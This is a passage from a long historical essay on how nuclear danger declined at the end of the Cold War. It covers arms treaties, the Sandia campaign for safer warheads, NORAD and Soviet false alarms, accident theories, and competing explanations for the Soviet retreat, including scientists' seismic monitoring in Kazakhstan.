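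The total number of warheads is still falling, but only because the United States and Russia are dismantling warheads they retired earlier. Kristensen and Korda's estimate of the military stockpiles rose by about 130 warheads during 2025.

### How destructive a war would be

*Decreasing the Risk of Nuclear War Is Hard, but Possible*, an article in The Latecomer by Matthew Gentzel, who helps run a nuclear policy fund, treats risk as probability multiplied by consequence. Halving the number of people a war would kill halves the risk, provided the war becomes no more likely. If the reduced damage makes leaders twice as likely to start the war, the overall risk is unchanged.

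Cutting warheads does not reduce the potential death toll proportionally, because a few hundred are enough to destroy the largest cities. A Hoover Institution paper cites an estimate that a nuclear war between India and Pakistan could kill 50 to 125 million people immediately if they attacked each other's cities. Together, the two countries have about 360 warheads, 3 percent of the world total. The American and Russian stockpiles are each at least ten times that size, so they are clearly still large enough to cause a catastrophe.

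The cuts still had benefits. A war with fewer warheads would probably produce less fallout and smoke, which matters most to countries that are not fighting. There are also fewer weapons that could be stolen or mishandled. But the fall from 70,000 warheads to 12,000 is weaker evidence for the treaties' value than it appears.

### How likely a war would be

Shorter-range missiles put more pressure on leaders because they arrive sooner. A ballistic missile on its most efficient path stays in the air for roughly √(2R/g) seconds, where R is its range in metres and g is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared. For the Pershing II, with a range of 1,800 kilometres, this gives 606 seconds, or about ten minutes. The formula ignores the curve of the Earth and the time the engine burns, so it is only approximate. An intercontinental missile takes up to 30 minutes.

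Podvig describes a Soviet practice of waiting for explosions before ordering a launch, which worked only if the leaders survived to give the order. With ten minutes of warning or less, they had a strong reason to act on an alarm before anyone could check it, or to give officers the authority to launch in advance.

The 120 Pershing IIs in Europe carried less than 0.2 percent of the world's warheads in 1986. Removing them may still have done more to prevent an inadvertent war than START did by removing thousands of strategic warheads, because a leader facing 6,000 accountable warheads has no more time to decide how to respond than one facing 10,000. The SS-20s had put West European governments under similar time pressure.

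This argument has limits. By American figures, the Pershing II could not quite reach Moscow from West Germany, although Soviet planners credited it with a longer range. Most of the American missiles that the treaty removed from Europe were cruise missiles, which would have taken around three hours to fly their full range of 2,500 kilometres. They caused concern because they flew too low for radar to detect. The treaty also did not cover missiles on submarines, so the shortest warning times remained.

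START addressed one motive for striking first by halving the number of SS-18s, the heaviest Soviet missiles. Each carried ten warheads, and the Soviet Union had about 308 of them before the treaty. With two warheads aimed at each silo, those missiles could have attacked 1,540 silos, more than the United States' total of about 1,000. The 154 that START allowed could attack 770. Other Soviet missiles could have covered the rest, so American silos were still vulnerable, but attacking all of them would have used up a larger share of the Soviet force.

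### Why launch on warning survived

Commanders have reason to launch on warning if they fear losing their missiles on the ground, and cutting both sides' forces by the same proportion does not reduce that danger. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles in silos and 2,000 warheads accurate enough to destroy the other side's silos, or two for each silo. If both cut their forces in half, each has 500 silos and faces 1,000 warheads, which is still two for each silo.

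The treaties also did not limit how quickly a missile could be fired. Readiness is harder to inspect than numbers, since a crew that has taken a missile off alert may be able to put it back on alert soon after the inspectors leave. Kristensen and Korda estimate that between 2,100 and 2,200 warheads were on high alert in January 2026, more than half of those deployed, and that nearly all of these were Russian or American. High alert allows a government to launch on warning, but does not mean that it plans to.

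### Whether the danger moved elsewhere

Governments may respond to a limit by building something it does not cover, or by taking more risks because they feel safer. Gentzel calls this risk compensation and compares it to American football, where better helmets may have encouraged players to tackle with their heads. The Russian scholar Chekov counts the INF Treaty's limited scope and its restriction to two countries among its most disputed features in *Five Years without the INF Treaty* (2024). The treaty did not cover missiles launched from ships or aircraft, or any that China built.

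In the short term, governments replaced few of the weapons they destroyed; otherwise the world total could not have fallen by more than 80 percent. Gentzel himself cites the late Cold War as a case where governments managed the problem, because both sides disarmed together and the Soviet Union knew it would lose a renewed arms race. The objection is stronger for recent years. China's arsenal has grown to about 620 warheads, and no treaty limits it. In 2023, a congressional commission cited China's growth when it recommended that the United States prepare to load its reserve warheads onto missiles.

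It is harder to tell whether leaders also became bolder. Gentzel notes that two rivals that both feel secure in their nuclear forces may be more willing to fight smaller wars. If so, an arsenal's ability to survive an attack should matter more than its size. The cuts of the 1990s left both countries well able to retaliate.

### Whether the cuts would have come anyway

Another objection is that the treaties only recorded what both governments already wanted to do. Kristensen and colleagues complain that officials often credit recent arms control agreements with the fall in warheads, when the vast majority of the decline happened in the 1990s. The United States removed warheads from its missiles several years ahead of the START timetable, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Nuclear Arms Reductions Roll On*. Russia ended up far below the limit of 1,600 missiles and bombers. The 1991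 initiatives showed that presidents could make large cuts without a treaty.

The objection is largely right about the size of the START cuts, since most of them took place after the Cold War ended. But it fails for the INF Treaty. The Soviet Union had rejected a total ban for years, then destroyed 1,000 more missiles than the United States did, including SS-20s that were among its most modern. It probably would not have scrapped the SS-20s without getting rid of the Pershing IIs in return.

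When a government cuts its forces for its own reasons, the other side still has to verify the cuts. In negotiating the Moscow Treaty of 2002, the United States insisted on reducing at its own pace and on being free to redeploy the warheads it removed. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Arms Control* explains that the treaty had no inspection system, so the United States and Russia relied on START's inspection system to monitor it.

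## Safer warheads and warning systems

The United States and the Soviet Union had to negotiate cuts in their arsenals, but each could make its own weapons and warning equipment safer without the other's agreement. By 1972 American engineers had worked out how to build much safer warheads. But American bombers on alert carried an older, more dangerous missile until 1990, because for years the engineers could not persuade the officials responsible to withdraw it.

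*Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990), written for the House Armed Services Committee by three physicists, distinguishes the control of nuclear weapons from their safety. Control means preventing unauthorised use, while safety means preventing accidental explosions and leaks of radioactive material, and the two need different equipment.

### Locks against unauthorised use

The main control device, which American officials call a permissive action link, is a coded electronic lock in the warhead's arming circuit. A thief, or an officer acting without orders, cannot arm the weapon without a code that higher commanders hold and release only with the order to use it. Later models shut down after several wrong attempts, so a thief could not try all million combinations of a six-digit code. The lock prevents a nuclear detonation even if somebody manages to launch the missile, according to *The Origins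 and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* by Bill Stevens (2001). Stevens ran the nuclear safety department at Sandia, which designs the non-nuclear parts of American warheads.

The United States first fitted these locks in the 1960s, mainly to weapons stationed with its NATO allies. The Joint Chiefs of Staff objected that no single device could improve both safety and readiness. They had some reason for concern, since the batteries in early locks could run down without warning and leave the weapon unusable. In 1981 most of the weapons still without locks were on bombers and ballistic missiles, which made up most of the long-range force. The Air Force's Strategic Air Command resisted locks on its bombs for almost twenty years before agreeing to them.

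In the early 1980s the Army wanted crews to practise countdowns on Pershing II missiles that were on alert, with the igniters and nuclear warheads installed. Crews would enter simulated codes, turn the launch key and stop one second before launch, with only the lock preventing a nuclear detonation. Stevens thought the idea absurd and drafted a statement for the Army's safety committee that recommended dropping it. The committee rejected it by five votes to two.

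A lock is no protection against a president who believes a false warning, because the codes go out with his order.

### Keeping a warhead inert in a fire

In January 1961 a B-52 bomber lost a wing over North Carolina and two hydrogen bombs fell. Several safety devices failed. According to the physicist Sidney Drell, who later led the congressional panel, a single switch that stayed off prevented a nuclear explosion in one of the bombs. A Sandia engineer recalled that switches of the same kind had moved by accident in about thirty other incidents.

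The Air Force nevertheless kept armed bombers in the air around the clock until January 1968, when one caught fire and crashed near Thule, in Greenland. The conventional explosives in its four bombs detonated and scattered plutonium. The Air Force then ended the flights, which removed the most dangerous routine at once, and the Pentagon set numerical limits for new warheads:

| Situation | Highest acceptable chance of a premature nuclear detonation |
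|---|---|
| Normal storage and handling | 1 in a billion over the warhead's lifetime |
| A fire, crash or other accident | 1 in a million per accident |
| The conventional explosive detonates at one point | 1 in a million of a nuclear yield above four pounds of TNT |

Earlier requirements often used the figure "one in a million" without specifying whether it applied to each weapon or to the whole stockpile. With 10,000 weapons, a one-in-a-million chance for each comes to about one in a hundred overall.

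Engineers could not easily show that the older weapons met the new limits. At Sandia, Stan Spray's team burned and crushed components and found that they behaved unpredictably. A charred circuit board could start to conduct electricity. Solder that was supposed to melt and break a circuit could flow back and reconnect it.

The engineers could not predict everything that would happen to a bomb in a burning aircraft, so they looked for a few features that would behave predictably in any accident. They put the parts that fire the detonators behind a barrier that keeps out stray electricity. Power can pass through only if two sturdy switches, the "strong links", both close. One closes when it receives a coded signal from the crew, with a pattern that lightning or a short circuit is very unlikely to produce. The other closes when the weapon detects the motion of a real flight, such as a particular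 spin. The barrier also encloses a "weak link", a part that the weapon needs in order to fire and that fails at a lower temperature than the strong links. A long fire may destroy the barrier, but by then the weak link should have failed and disabled the weapon.

This design reached the stockpile in 1977, in a version of the B61 bomb. It prevents a nuclear explosion but does not stop the conventional explosive from scattering plutonium. To reduce that risk, the laboratories developed an insensitive explosive that is much harder to set off in a crash. It has about two-thirds as much energy per pound as the explosive it replaces, so the warhead has to be heavier or less powerful. The Navy's W88 warhead, designed in 1983, does not use the insensitive explosive, although the warheads sit close to a rocket motor whose propellant can detonate.

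### The campaign at Sandia

Safer designs for new warheads did not make the thousands of older ones in service any safer. Bob Peurifoy became Sandia's director of weapon development in September 1973 and read the accident reports, many of which the military had not shown to weapon designers. By the end of the year he had concluded that the bombs and missiles carried by aircraft needed urgent attention.

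Peurifoy first met resistance from his own managers. In February 1974, some of them argued that asking for a refit would imply Sandia had made mistakes, that newer weapons would replace the old ones anyway, and that the money would be better spent on research. Peurifoy and his superior, Glenn Fowler, then briefed the general in charge of military applications at the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that built the weapons. The general took no action.

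On 15 November 1974 Fowler put the warning in writing. He asked the government to retire or refit seven types of weapon and replace four others over the next decade. Until then, he wrote, it should keep these weapons on alert only for missions "absolutely required for national security reasons." The main response was a joint study of the whole stockpile. Stevens describes the official reaction as mostly delay, but he praises the study's technical work, so poor analysis did not cause the delay.

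Starting in 1975, Spray showed burned circuit boards to visiting officials. Stevens estimated that 2,200 people had attended about 245 briefings by mid-1985, roughly 800 of them from outside Sandia. The first two senior visitors reacted angrily. Others were receptive, but few had the authority to withdraw a weapon.

The armed services had reasons to resist new safety devices. Their job was to have weapons ready for war, and they believed their handling procedures were safe. In the 1960s, a safety device on a submarine warhead had failed so badly that the Navy had almost no confidence the warhead would work, and had to replace every one. Refits also competed with new weapons for money, and one official estimate put the cost of refitting two types of bomb at $360 million. According to Peurifoy's notes, the Air Force would accept new safety devices if they required no changes to its aircraft,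 no extra work for crews and none of its own money.

Peurifoy had more influence over new weapons, because they could not enter service without Sandia's approval. He refused to approve any that lacked the new devices. When Strategic Air Command finally ordered control boxes for its bomb locks, he quietly had a generator for the coded safety signal built into them. By 1988 only two of the eleven types named in Fowler's letter were still a concern. One was the Mark 28 bomb, whose refit had begun in 1984 and stopped a year later when the money ran out. The other was the warhead of the SRAM-A, a short-range missile carried by bombers on runway alert.

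In September 1980, a B-52 carrying SRAM-A missiles caught fire on the ground at Grand Forks, North Dakota, but the wind blew the flames away from the weapons. The director of the Livermore laboratory later told senators that if the wind had blown the other way, the result could have been worse than Chernobyl. The Air Force answered such concerns by saying it had improved its fire-fighting and would soon retire the missiles.

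### What changed the decision

In 1988 the Energy Department, which had inherited the warhead programme, asked a panel under Gordon Moe, a former White House adviser, to review how it managed safety. The panel warned that the risk of an accident would remain "unacceptably high" until the government dealt with the known problems, but senior officials did not act. In April 1989 Senator John Glenn visited Sandia during a campaign trip and heard Peurifoy's briefing. When Glenn learned that the new energy secretary, James Watkins, did not know about the problems, he said he would raise them with Watkins, with whom he was about to travel.

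Watkins took the matter to the defense secretary, Dick Cheney, and their departments commissioned another study. A Pentagon official insisted that the study calculate the probability of an accident, although the Energy Department had long argued that damaged hardware was too unpredictable for that. The study, which appeared in July 1990, supported the Energy Department's view that the missile was not safe enough.

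The argument was public by May 1990, when Energy Department officials told a Senate committee that all the weapons were now safe, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Warhead Safety Problems Cited* (1990). The directors of the three weapons laboratories contradicted them and unanimously advised taking the SRAM-A off alert, the Roanoke Times (1990) reported. Cheney took the missile off alert temporarily in June and permanently in December.

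Stevens calls it "nonsensical" to credit the laboratory directors, who in his view were caught unprepared. He gives more weight to years of persistence, Glenn's chance visit and a leak to the press. He was Peurifoy's ally and admits that others may interpret the events differently. The hearing probably mattered more than he suggests, because Cheney acted within weeks of it, before the study was finished. But the directors would have had little to say without the evidence that Peurifoy's group had spent years collecting.

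Drell's panel reported in December 1990, so it cannot have caused the June decision. Its members told the House Armed Services Committee they were worried that officials had left serious problems "unattended for so many years" after learning of them. They recommended the new electrical safety system for every weapon, and insensitive explosives and fire-resistant cores for all weapons carried by aircraft. They also wanted to shift the burden of proof to a weapon's supporters, who would have to show that it was safe. Finally, they proposed independent "red teams" that would look for faults and could take unresolved disputes to the defense and energy secretaries. This addressed Peurifoy's main difficulty, that he had good evidence but no direct route to anyone who could act on it.

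How much risk the campaign removed is uncertain. The physicist Kidder told Congress in *Assessment of the Safety of US Nuclear Weapons* that the safety record was "perfect", since no American weapon had produced an accidental nuclear explosion. The end of airborne alert in 1968 probably prevented more accidents than any later redesign. Not every weapon needed a refit. The Los Alamos Study Group, which campaigns for a smaller arsenal, argues in *Nuclear Weapons Safety* that retirements and better handling resolved most of the panel's concerns. President Bush took all bombers off daily alert in September 1991, so Cheney's order brought the SRAM-A's withdrawal forward by only about fifteen months. The campaign's larger achievement was the safer design of weapons built after 1976.

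### Three false alarms

Safer warheads do not stop a government from launching them deliberately in response to a false warning. On 9 November 1979, a technician loaded a training tape into a live computer at NORAD, the American-Canadian command that watches for missile attacks, and its displays showed a large Soviet strike. Officers contacted the radar sites and established within six minutes that the radars had detected no missiles, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War*. NORAD afterwards built a separate facility for testing software away from the live system.

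The alarm of 3 June 1980 came from a failed computer chip. NORAD constantly tested its communication lines by sending command posts messages in the same format as an attack warning, with zeros in place of the number of missiles. The chip turned some of the zeros into twos. Bomber crews started their engines, but the numbers on the displays kept changing without a pattern, and the satellites and radars showed no attack. The same chip caused another alarm three days later, while engineers were still looking for the fault. NORAD then added checks for transmission errors and changed the test messages so that nobody could mistake them for an attack warning.

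These repairs dealt with the two faults but gave officers no more time to investigate an alarm. After two American false alarms, commanders reportedly relieved the officers on duty for taking eight minutes to make sense of confusing data. This would have encouraged their successors to decide faster.

On 26 September 1983 a Soviet satellite signalled an attack by five American missiles. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, who was in command at the warning centre, found no fault in the satellite, and procedures called for him to report an attack. He reported a false alarm instead, partly on instinct and partly because he did not believe the United States would start a war with five missiles. Sunlight reflected from high clouds had triggered the sensors. Soviet engineers later made such errors less likely by comparing the readings with those of a satellite in a different orbit, which viewed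 the same clouds from another angle.

The Union of Concerned Scientists, which campaigns to take missiles off alert, suggests that another officer might have made a "tragic" decision. Petrov prevented a false report from reaching his superiors during a very tense month. But he could not launch anything himself, and ground radars would not have confirmed the attack. If Podvig is right about how cautiously Soviet leaders treated such alarms, several more people would have had to make mistakes before a war began.

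### The thin Soviet record

Petrov's story became widely known only in the 1990s, and much of it rests on his own recollections. There is no Soviet equivalent of the American accident reports, the congressional hearings or Stevens's history, so we cannot say whether Soviet engineers campaigned for safer warheads as Peurifoy did, or how Soviet warheads would have behaved in a fire.

Some evidence suggests that Soviet practice was in some ways more cautious than American practice. The Soviet Union did not routinely keep armed strategic bombers on alert, in the air or on the ground, so it had fewer chances of an accident like those at Thule and Grand Forks. During the Able Archer alert, helicopters had to carry nuclear weapons from storage sites to the units that would use them, which implies that aircrews did not normally have them at hand. Soviet designers also set the very strict target for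 unauthorised launches that Podvig's source described, but a target is weak evidence of performance, and no independent body has published a test of whether they met it.

### Two theories of accidents

Researchers disagree about whether organisations can make dangerous technologies safe enough. High reliability theory came from a group, including Todd La Porte at Berkeley, that studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, where serious accidents were surprisingly rare. In Scott Sagan's summary, the theory holds that an organisation can be very safe if its leaders put safety first and it has backups for important parts, trains frontline staff to make good decisions, and learns from its mistakes.

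The sociologist Charles Perrow was more pessimistic. In *Normal Accidents* (1984) he argued that some systems will have serious accidents however well people run them. These systems are complex, so small faults combine in ways nobody foresaw, and tightly coupled, so one failure leads to the next before anyone can intervene. Examples include nuclear reactors and missile forces that must respond within minutes.

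In *The Limits of Safety* (1993) Sagan tested the two theories against the history of American nuclear forces. These seemed to favour high reliability theory, since they had large budgets, strict discipline and no accidental war. He looked in declassified records for the close calls that Perrow's theory would predict, and found many:

- On 25 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing a fence and set off a sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin the wrong alarm rang, and pilots headed for the runway in fighters armed with nuclear weapons. An officer drove out to stop them. The intruder in Duluth was a bear.
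- Three days later, radar operators in New Jersey reported a missile from Cuba. A test tape had been running just as a satellite came over the horizon.
- The bomber that crashed near Thule in 1968 belonged to a patrol that watched over the warning radar there, in case its communications failed. If one of its bombs had exploded and destroyed the radar, the loss of contact could have looked like a Soviet attack.

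The Thule case is Sagan's best evidence against relying on backups, because the backup created a new way for the system to fail. The other two cases raise doubts about whether organisations learn from their mistakes. A test tape helped cause a false alarm in 1962, and seventeen years later NORAD still allowed another test tape onto a live computer. Sagan concluded that the history supported Perrow more than the optimists, and that organisations often fail to learn because officials protect their reputations and keep accidents secret.

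La Porte replied in 1994 that Sagan had attributed to La Porte's group a bolder theory than it had proposed. The group had described how some organisations achieved very good records, but had not claimed that anyone could rule out accidents. The objection is fair, but it doesn't settle whether a nuclear force can meet the group's conditions when its main purpose is to be ready for war.

A stronger reply is that somebody caught every error Sagan describes before it led to a nuclear explosion. Perrow's theory does not predict how often accidents should happen, so decades without one cannot easily refute it. But a good record can also hide a high risk. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* broke up in 1986, NASA's managers put the chance of a catastrophe at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while later analysis put it closer to 1 in 100. Even at 1 in 100, the 24 earlier flights had a 79 percent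 chance of all succeeding.

The Sandia campaign provides some evidence for each side. Engineers studied past accidents, found the weakness and removed it from new weapons, as high reliability theory predicts. But the services withheld accident reports from the designers, and the old weapons stayed on alert for more than fifteen years after Fowler's letter, which fits Sagan's account. Organisations seem to learn more easily when they can apply a lesson to the next product than when they have to admit that the current one is unsafe.

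If Perrow is right, better chips and software will not be enough, and governments should also give people more time to catch mistakes. One way is to make missiles unable to launch at short notice. Every American Minuteman silo has a safety switch that stops the rocket motor from igniting while maintenance workers are there. In 1991 crews used these switches to take 450 missiles off alert within two days, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists. American officials have resisted taking the remaining missiles off alert because, in a crisis, each side might rush to put its missiles back on alert. The group replies that neither side would need to rush if the United States gave up its plans to launch on warning and relied on its submarines, which would survive a first strike.

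## Competing explanations of why the danger fell

The United States and the Soviet Union were close to confrontation in 1983, but by 1991 they were cutting their arsenals together. If their agreements helped bring about this change, other governments may be able to learn from them. But the agreements may have had little effect if the Soviet Union was already moving toward peace because it was running out of money.

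### Pressure from Washington

Many of Reagan's admirers believe that his military build-up forced Moscow to give way. The encyclopedia article *Cold War Termination* summarises Peter Schweizer's argument that by 1985 American pressure had added so much to the Soviet Union's problems that Gorbachev had few alternatives to an accommodation.

Some of Gorbachev's remarks support this. About a year after taking office, he told the Politburo that the Americans were counting on Soviet fear of SDI and were applying pressure "to exhaust us", as quoted by the historian Sarah Paine on the Dwarkesh Podcast. In October 1986 he said the Soviet Union would lose another round of the arms race "because we are already at the limit of our capabilities."

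In the History News Network's *Did Reagan's Military Build-Up Really Lead to Victory in the Cold War?*, the historian Lawrence Wittner argues that it did not. He claims that no evidence of such an effect has emerged from Soviet sources, and quotes Gorbachev's adviser Aleksandr Yakovlev, who said the American hard line "played no role. None." Wittner goes too far, because Gorbachev's remarks to the Politburo are evidence that the arms race worried him, and former Soviet officials have an obvious reason to deny Reagan the credit.

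But SDI did more to obstruct agreement than to bring it about, as the failure at Reykjavik showed. Gorbachev's scientific advisers argued that the Soviet Union could defeat such a system with much cheaper countermeasures. Von Hippel recalls that in February 1987 the physicist Andrei Sakharov, whom Gorbachev had just released from internal exile, called SDI "a Maginot Line in space". That December Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty without any limits on SDI. He seems to have made the concession after becoming less afraid of the programme.

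The build-up is a better explanation of the INF Treaty itself, since Moscow gave up its SS-20s to be rid of the Pershing IIs.

### Reagan's change of course

Beth Fischer's *The Reagan Reversal* also gives Reagan a leading role, but for nearly the opposite reason. She argues that he began seeking better relations fifteen months before Gorbachev took office. Her evidence includes two speeches described in the Hoover Institution's *Reagan's Plan*. On 31 October 1983, Deputy Secretary of State Kenneth Dam presented the Soviet Union as the greatest possible threat to American and global security. On 16 January 1984, Reagan called for dialogue on television. According to the reference site American Foreign Relations, Fischer holds that he had become increasingly aware that the confrontation could get out of control and end in nuclear war.

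Able Archer took place between the two speeches, so her account would make the war scare a turning point. But the change had started earlier. The State Department's Office of the Historian dates Secretary of State George Shultz's four-part agenda for talks with Moscow to early 1983. In October, before the exercise, Reagan told Shultz that he might visit Andropov and propose eliminating all nuclear weapons. These facts suggest that Reagan moved gradually and that the autumn's alarms strengthened views he already held.

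The January speech did not calm Moscow. At the time, The New York Review of Books attributed Reagan's softer tone largely to pressure from West European allies and reported that senior Soviet officials were still alarmed. His change of course mattered more once he had a partner in Gorbachev. Anatoly Dobrynin, the longtime Soviet ambassador and no admirer of the early Reagan, later said that Gorbachev could not have launched his reforms if Reagan had remained hostile. *Ronald Reagan and the Cold War* (2018) calls Reagan Gorbachev's "minor, yet indispensable" partner, and ranks his emotional intelligence above his military build-up. This seems about right, since many people in Washington would have treated Gorbachev's offers as a trick.

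### A superpower in decline

Others think the main cause was economic. Brooks and Wohlforth (2000), in *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War*, argue that economic decline made it increasingly hard for any Soviet leader to continue the rivalry. Soviet growth rates halved between 1975 and 1980. In the early 1980s defence took 15 to 20 percent of national output, at least four times the American share, and subsidies to Eastern Europe were rising.

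The Soviet Union was also falling behind in the electronics that new weapons needed. In 1987 it produced 51,000 personal computers, while the United States produced more than 8.6 million. Western firms were increasingly sharing research costs and spreading production across several countries, while Soviet industry had to develop and make nearly everything within its own bloc.

Brooks and Wohlforth's best evidence comes from men who disliked Gorbachev's ideas. Marshal Dmitry Yazov, the defence minister who joined the coup against him in 1991, later agreed that the Soviet Union had to get out of the Cold War because it lacked the power to oppose all the rich states of NATO. Igor Belousov, who oversaw the arms industry, told colleagues that "we need START like we need bread and water." These admissions are credible because hardliners who blamed Gorbachev for the Soviet collapse had strong reason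 to claim that the country could have carried on.

A government in decline can retreat, but it can also cut consumption to pay for weapons, muddle through, or start a war while it is still strong. In *Power, Ideas, and New Evidence on the Cold War's End*, English (2002) accused Brooks and Wohlforth of neglecting the influence of Gorbachev's reformers. In *From Old Thinking to New Thinking in Qualitative Research*, Brooks and Wohlforth (2002) replied that they had never called retreat inevitable, only the most likely response. They noted that English accepted decline as a necessary cause but had not said how likely he thought the alternatives were.

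The two sides therefore disagree less than they appear to. Brooks and Wohlforth also say that their evidence explains the general Soviet retreat but not every bargaining position. This limit matters here because decisions to stop testing or admit inspectors were bargaining positions.

### Gorbachev and the new thinking

Gorbachev and his circle held that neither superpower could make itself safe by frightening the other, and that avoiding nuclear war mattered more than the struggle between communism and capitalism. They called this approach "new thinking". The simplest argument for its importance is that Konstantin Chernenko, Gorbachev's predecessor, faced the same economy and the same American president but did not make the same proposals.

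Gorbachev's background may help explain the difference. Zubok points out in *Gorbachev's Nuclear Learning* that Stalin, Khrushchev and Brezhnev were obsessed with strategic weapons and looked after the industries that built them. Gorbachev had run the party in a farming region and came to nuclear questions only a few years before he took power. He had fewer past decisions to defend, and he listened to scientists from outside the military.

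The hardliners may have complied for political as well as economic reasons. Brown (2007), in *Perestroika and the End of the Cold War*, credits a combination of new leadership, new ideas and long-established institutional power. The Soviet system gave its general secretary great authority over officials, including those who disagreed with him. Yazov and Belousov may have accepted cuts because they saw the budget figures, because they were used to obeying, or both.

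The new thinkers also learned partly from economic failure, as Brooks and Wohlforth stress, so the influence of ideas is hard to separate from that of money. Jack Matlock, Reagan's adviser on the Soviet Union and later his ambassador in Moscow, cites both. According to a review of his work in The New York Review of Books, he holds that Gorbachev had abandoned the main assumptions of the Cold War by the end of 1988, and also knew that an economy short of oil revenue could hardly afford another arms race.

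### The freeze movement and the European protests

In the early 1980s millions of people in the United States and Western Europe protested against nuclear weapons. The American campaign demanded a "freeze", in which both superpowers would stop adding to their arsenals. About a million people gathered in New York's Central Park on 12 June 1982, according to *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race* (von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran, 2026). Protesters in Western Europe mainly opposed NATO's plan to deploy Pershing II and cruise missiles.

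Wittner argues that the protests pushed Reagan toward negotiation. Reagan had opposed every nuclear agreement his predecessors signed, but in his radio address of April 1982 he told the protesters, "I'm with you!" Neither Able Archer nor Gorbachev can explain this shift, because it came well before Able Archer and almost three years before Gorbachev took power. The protests were probably not the only cause, since Congress and the European allies were also pressing Reagan. But both answered to voters, so some of their pressure came indirectly from the protests.

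Wittner thinks antinuclear campaigners influenced Moscow as well. Gorbachev said that the new thinking had absorbed the conclusions of scientists, physicians and antiwar organisations. His statement is weaker evidence, because he had a political interest in praising his Western supporters, but his policies on nuclear testing closely resembled what such groups had proposed.

The movement failed to achieve its main demands. Reagan never accepted a freeze, and the missiles arrived in Europe on schedule. If the European protesters had stopped the deployment, NATO would have had no Pershing IIs to trade for the SS-20s. Reagan announced SDI nine months after the Central Park rally. If he did so partly to answer the public's fear of nuclear war, the protests helped produce the programme that later held up START. The movement seems to have done more to make Reagan want an agreement than to shape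 the terms of any agreement.

### American seismometers in Kazakhstan

Scientists had less political power than the protesters, but they could offer officials worked-out proposals. In *Unarmed Forces*, Evangelista credits networks of scientists and physicians on both sides with promoting arms control ideas inside the Soviet Union. These networks included the Pugwash movement, which brought together scientists from East and West, and International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War. In a 2023 lecture, *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War*, he listed their methods as joint policy proposals, appeals to the other side's public or legislature, and direct action. A 1986 project to monitor nuclear tests involved all three.

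The 1963 nuclear test ban left out underground tests, largely because Washington and Moscow could not agree on how to check for them. The Soviet Union refused the American demand for up to five inspections a year at the sites of suspicious tremors, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025). American opponents of a ban on underground tests claimed that the Soviets could hide a test because setting it off in a huge cavern would weaken the seismic signal by a factor of 300.

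The contacts behind the project grew out of the dispute over SDI. After Reagan announced the programme in 1983, the physicist Evgeny Velikhov set up a committee of Soviet scientists, which wrote to ask American colleagues whether they still opposed missile defences. The Federation of American Scientists replied that it still opposed them, and the committee invited the Federation's leaders to Moscow, as Physics Today's *Gorbachev's unofficial arms control advisers* recounts. Velikhov went to Britain with Gorbachev in December 1984 and became his close adviser soon afterwards.

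Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests on 6 August 1985, and Reagan declined to join him. That October, at a conference in Copenhagen, Velikhov suggested that scientists monitor the test site without waiting for governments. At a workshop in Moscow the following May, Thomas Cochran of the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, proposed seismic stations around the main test sites in both countries. Velikhov cleared the idea with his government over a weekend. The NRDC's chairman, Adrian DeWind, signed the agreement on 28 May 1986, and American seismologists arrived in Kazakhstan with their equipment six weeks later, on 9 July.

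The American and Soviet teams set up three stations and put the permanent instruments in boreholes 100 metres deep, away from surface noise. The instruments could record higher frequencies than earthquake studies usually use. A Norwegian station had shown the advantage of this in September 1979, when a distant earthquake dominated its recording at about 1 to 3 hertz but a nuclear test of only half a kiloton in Kazakhstan stood out clearly at about 3 to 5 hertz. The teams later set off chemical explosions near their stations to measure how well the local rock carried the waves.

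American foundations paid for the project. The NRDC quickly raised $1 million from them, according to *Adventures in Nuclear Arms Control* (2021). Foundations could act fast because they did not have to wait for a treaty or a vote in Congress. But the project also needed government approval. Velikhov needed permission to admit foreigners to a secret region, and DeWind used his connections in the Reagan administration to speed up permits for shipping the seismometers and for stations on federal land in Nevada.

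In August 1986 the House of Representatives voted to halt all but the smallest American tests as long as the Soviet Union did the same. The congressional aide who devised the measure says in Columbia University's *Christopher Paine Oral History* that its success was "a complete surprise" even to supporters of a test ban. The Senate took another six years to agree to stop testing. The resulting law required talks on a full test ban, and negotiators finished a treaty in 1996. The treaty has never entered into force, but von Hippel and colleagues report that every nuclear-armed country except North Korea has complied with it since 1998.

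The Soviet delegation in Stockholm accepted foreign inspectors within weeks of the seismologists' arrival. The seismologists' project may have made that easier by showing that foreigners with instruments did no harm, but Gorbachev may have approved both because he wanted more openness. Much of the detailed history comes from participants, who emphasise what they achieved. Amramina and Pilipenko conclude in *Советско-американский проект* ("The Soviet-American Project") that non-governmental organisations can achieve what politicians cannot. Such organisations can act faster, but the scientists could not have entered Kazakhstan unless a politician had wanted them there.

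The United States said it kept ship-based nuclear cruise missiles out of START because inspectors could not tell them from conventional ones without intrusive checks. For a later experiment, in July 1989, Velikhov borrowed a Soviet cruiser with a nuclear-armed missile aboard, and a neutron detector on a helicopter picked up the warhead from 70 metres away. This showed that detection was possible, but the United States opposed the limits anyway and still refused to include the missiles.

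### What changed before and after March 1985

Gorbachev took office in March 1985, which gives us a rough way to test these accounts. They lead us to expect different things before and after that date:

| Main cause | Before March 1985 | After March 1985 |
|---|---|---|
| American build-up | Soviet concessions as the pressure grows | Further concessions |
| Reagan's change of course | Better relations from early 1984 | Steady improvement |
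| Economic decline | Soviet restraint from about 1980 | Larger cuts as the economy worsens |
| New thinking | Little change in Soviet policy | A sharp break |
| Public protest | A softer American position from about 1982 | Soviet proposals that resemble the movement's |
| Scientists' networks | New contacts but few results | Soviet policies that follow the scientists' advice |

The build-up explanation fits the years before 1985 poorly. When the American missiles reached Europe in late 1983, the Soviet Union left the arms talks, resumed deploying SS-20s and moved missile submarines closer to the American coast. Dobrynin recalled that Reagan's hard line had strengthened the officials in Moscow who wanted to respond with a hard line of their own. Supporters of this explanation who argue that pressure takes time to work still need to explain why it began to work just as a new leader took over.

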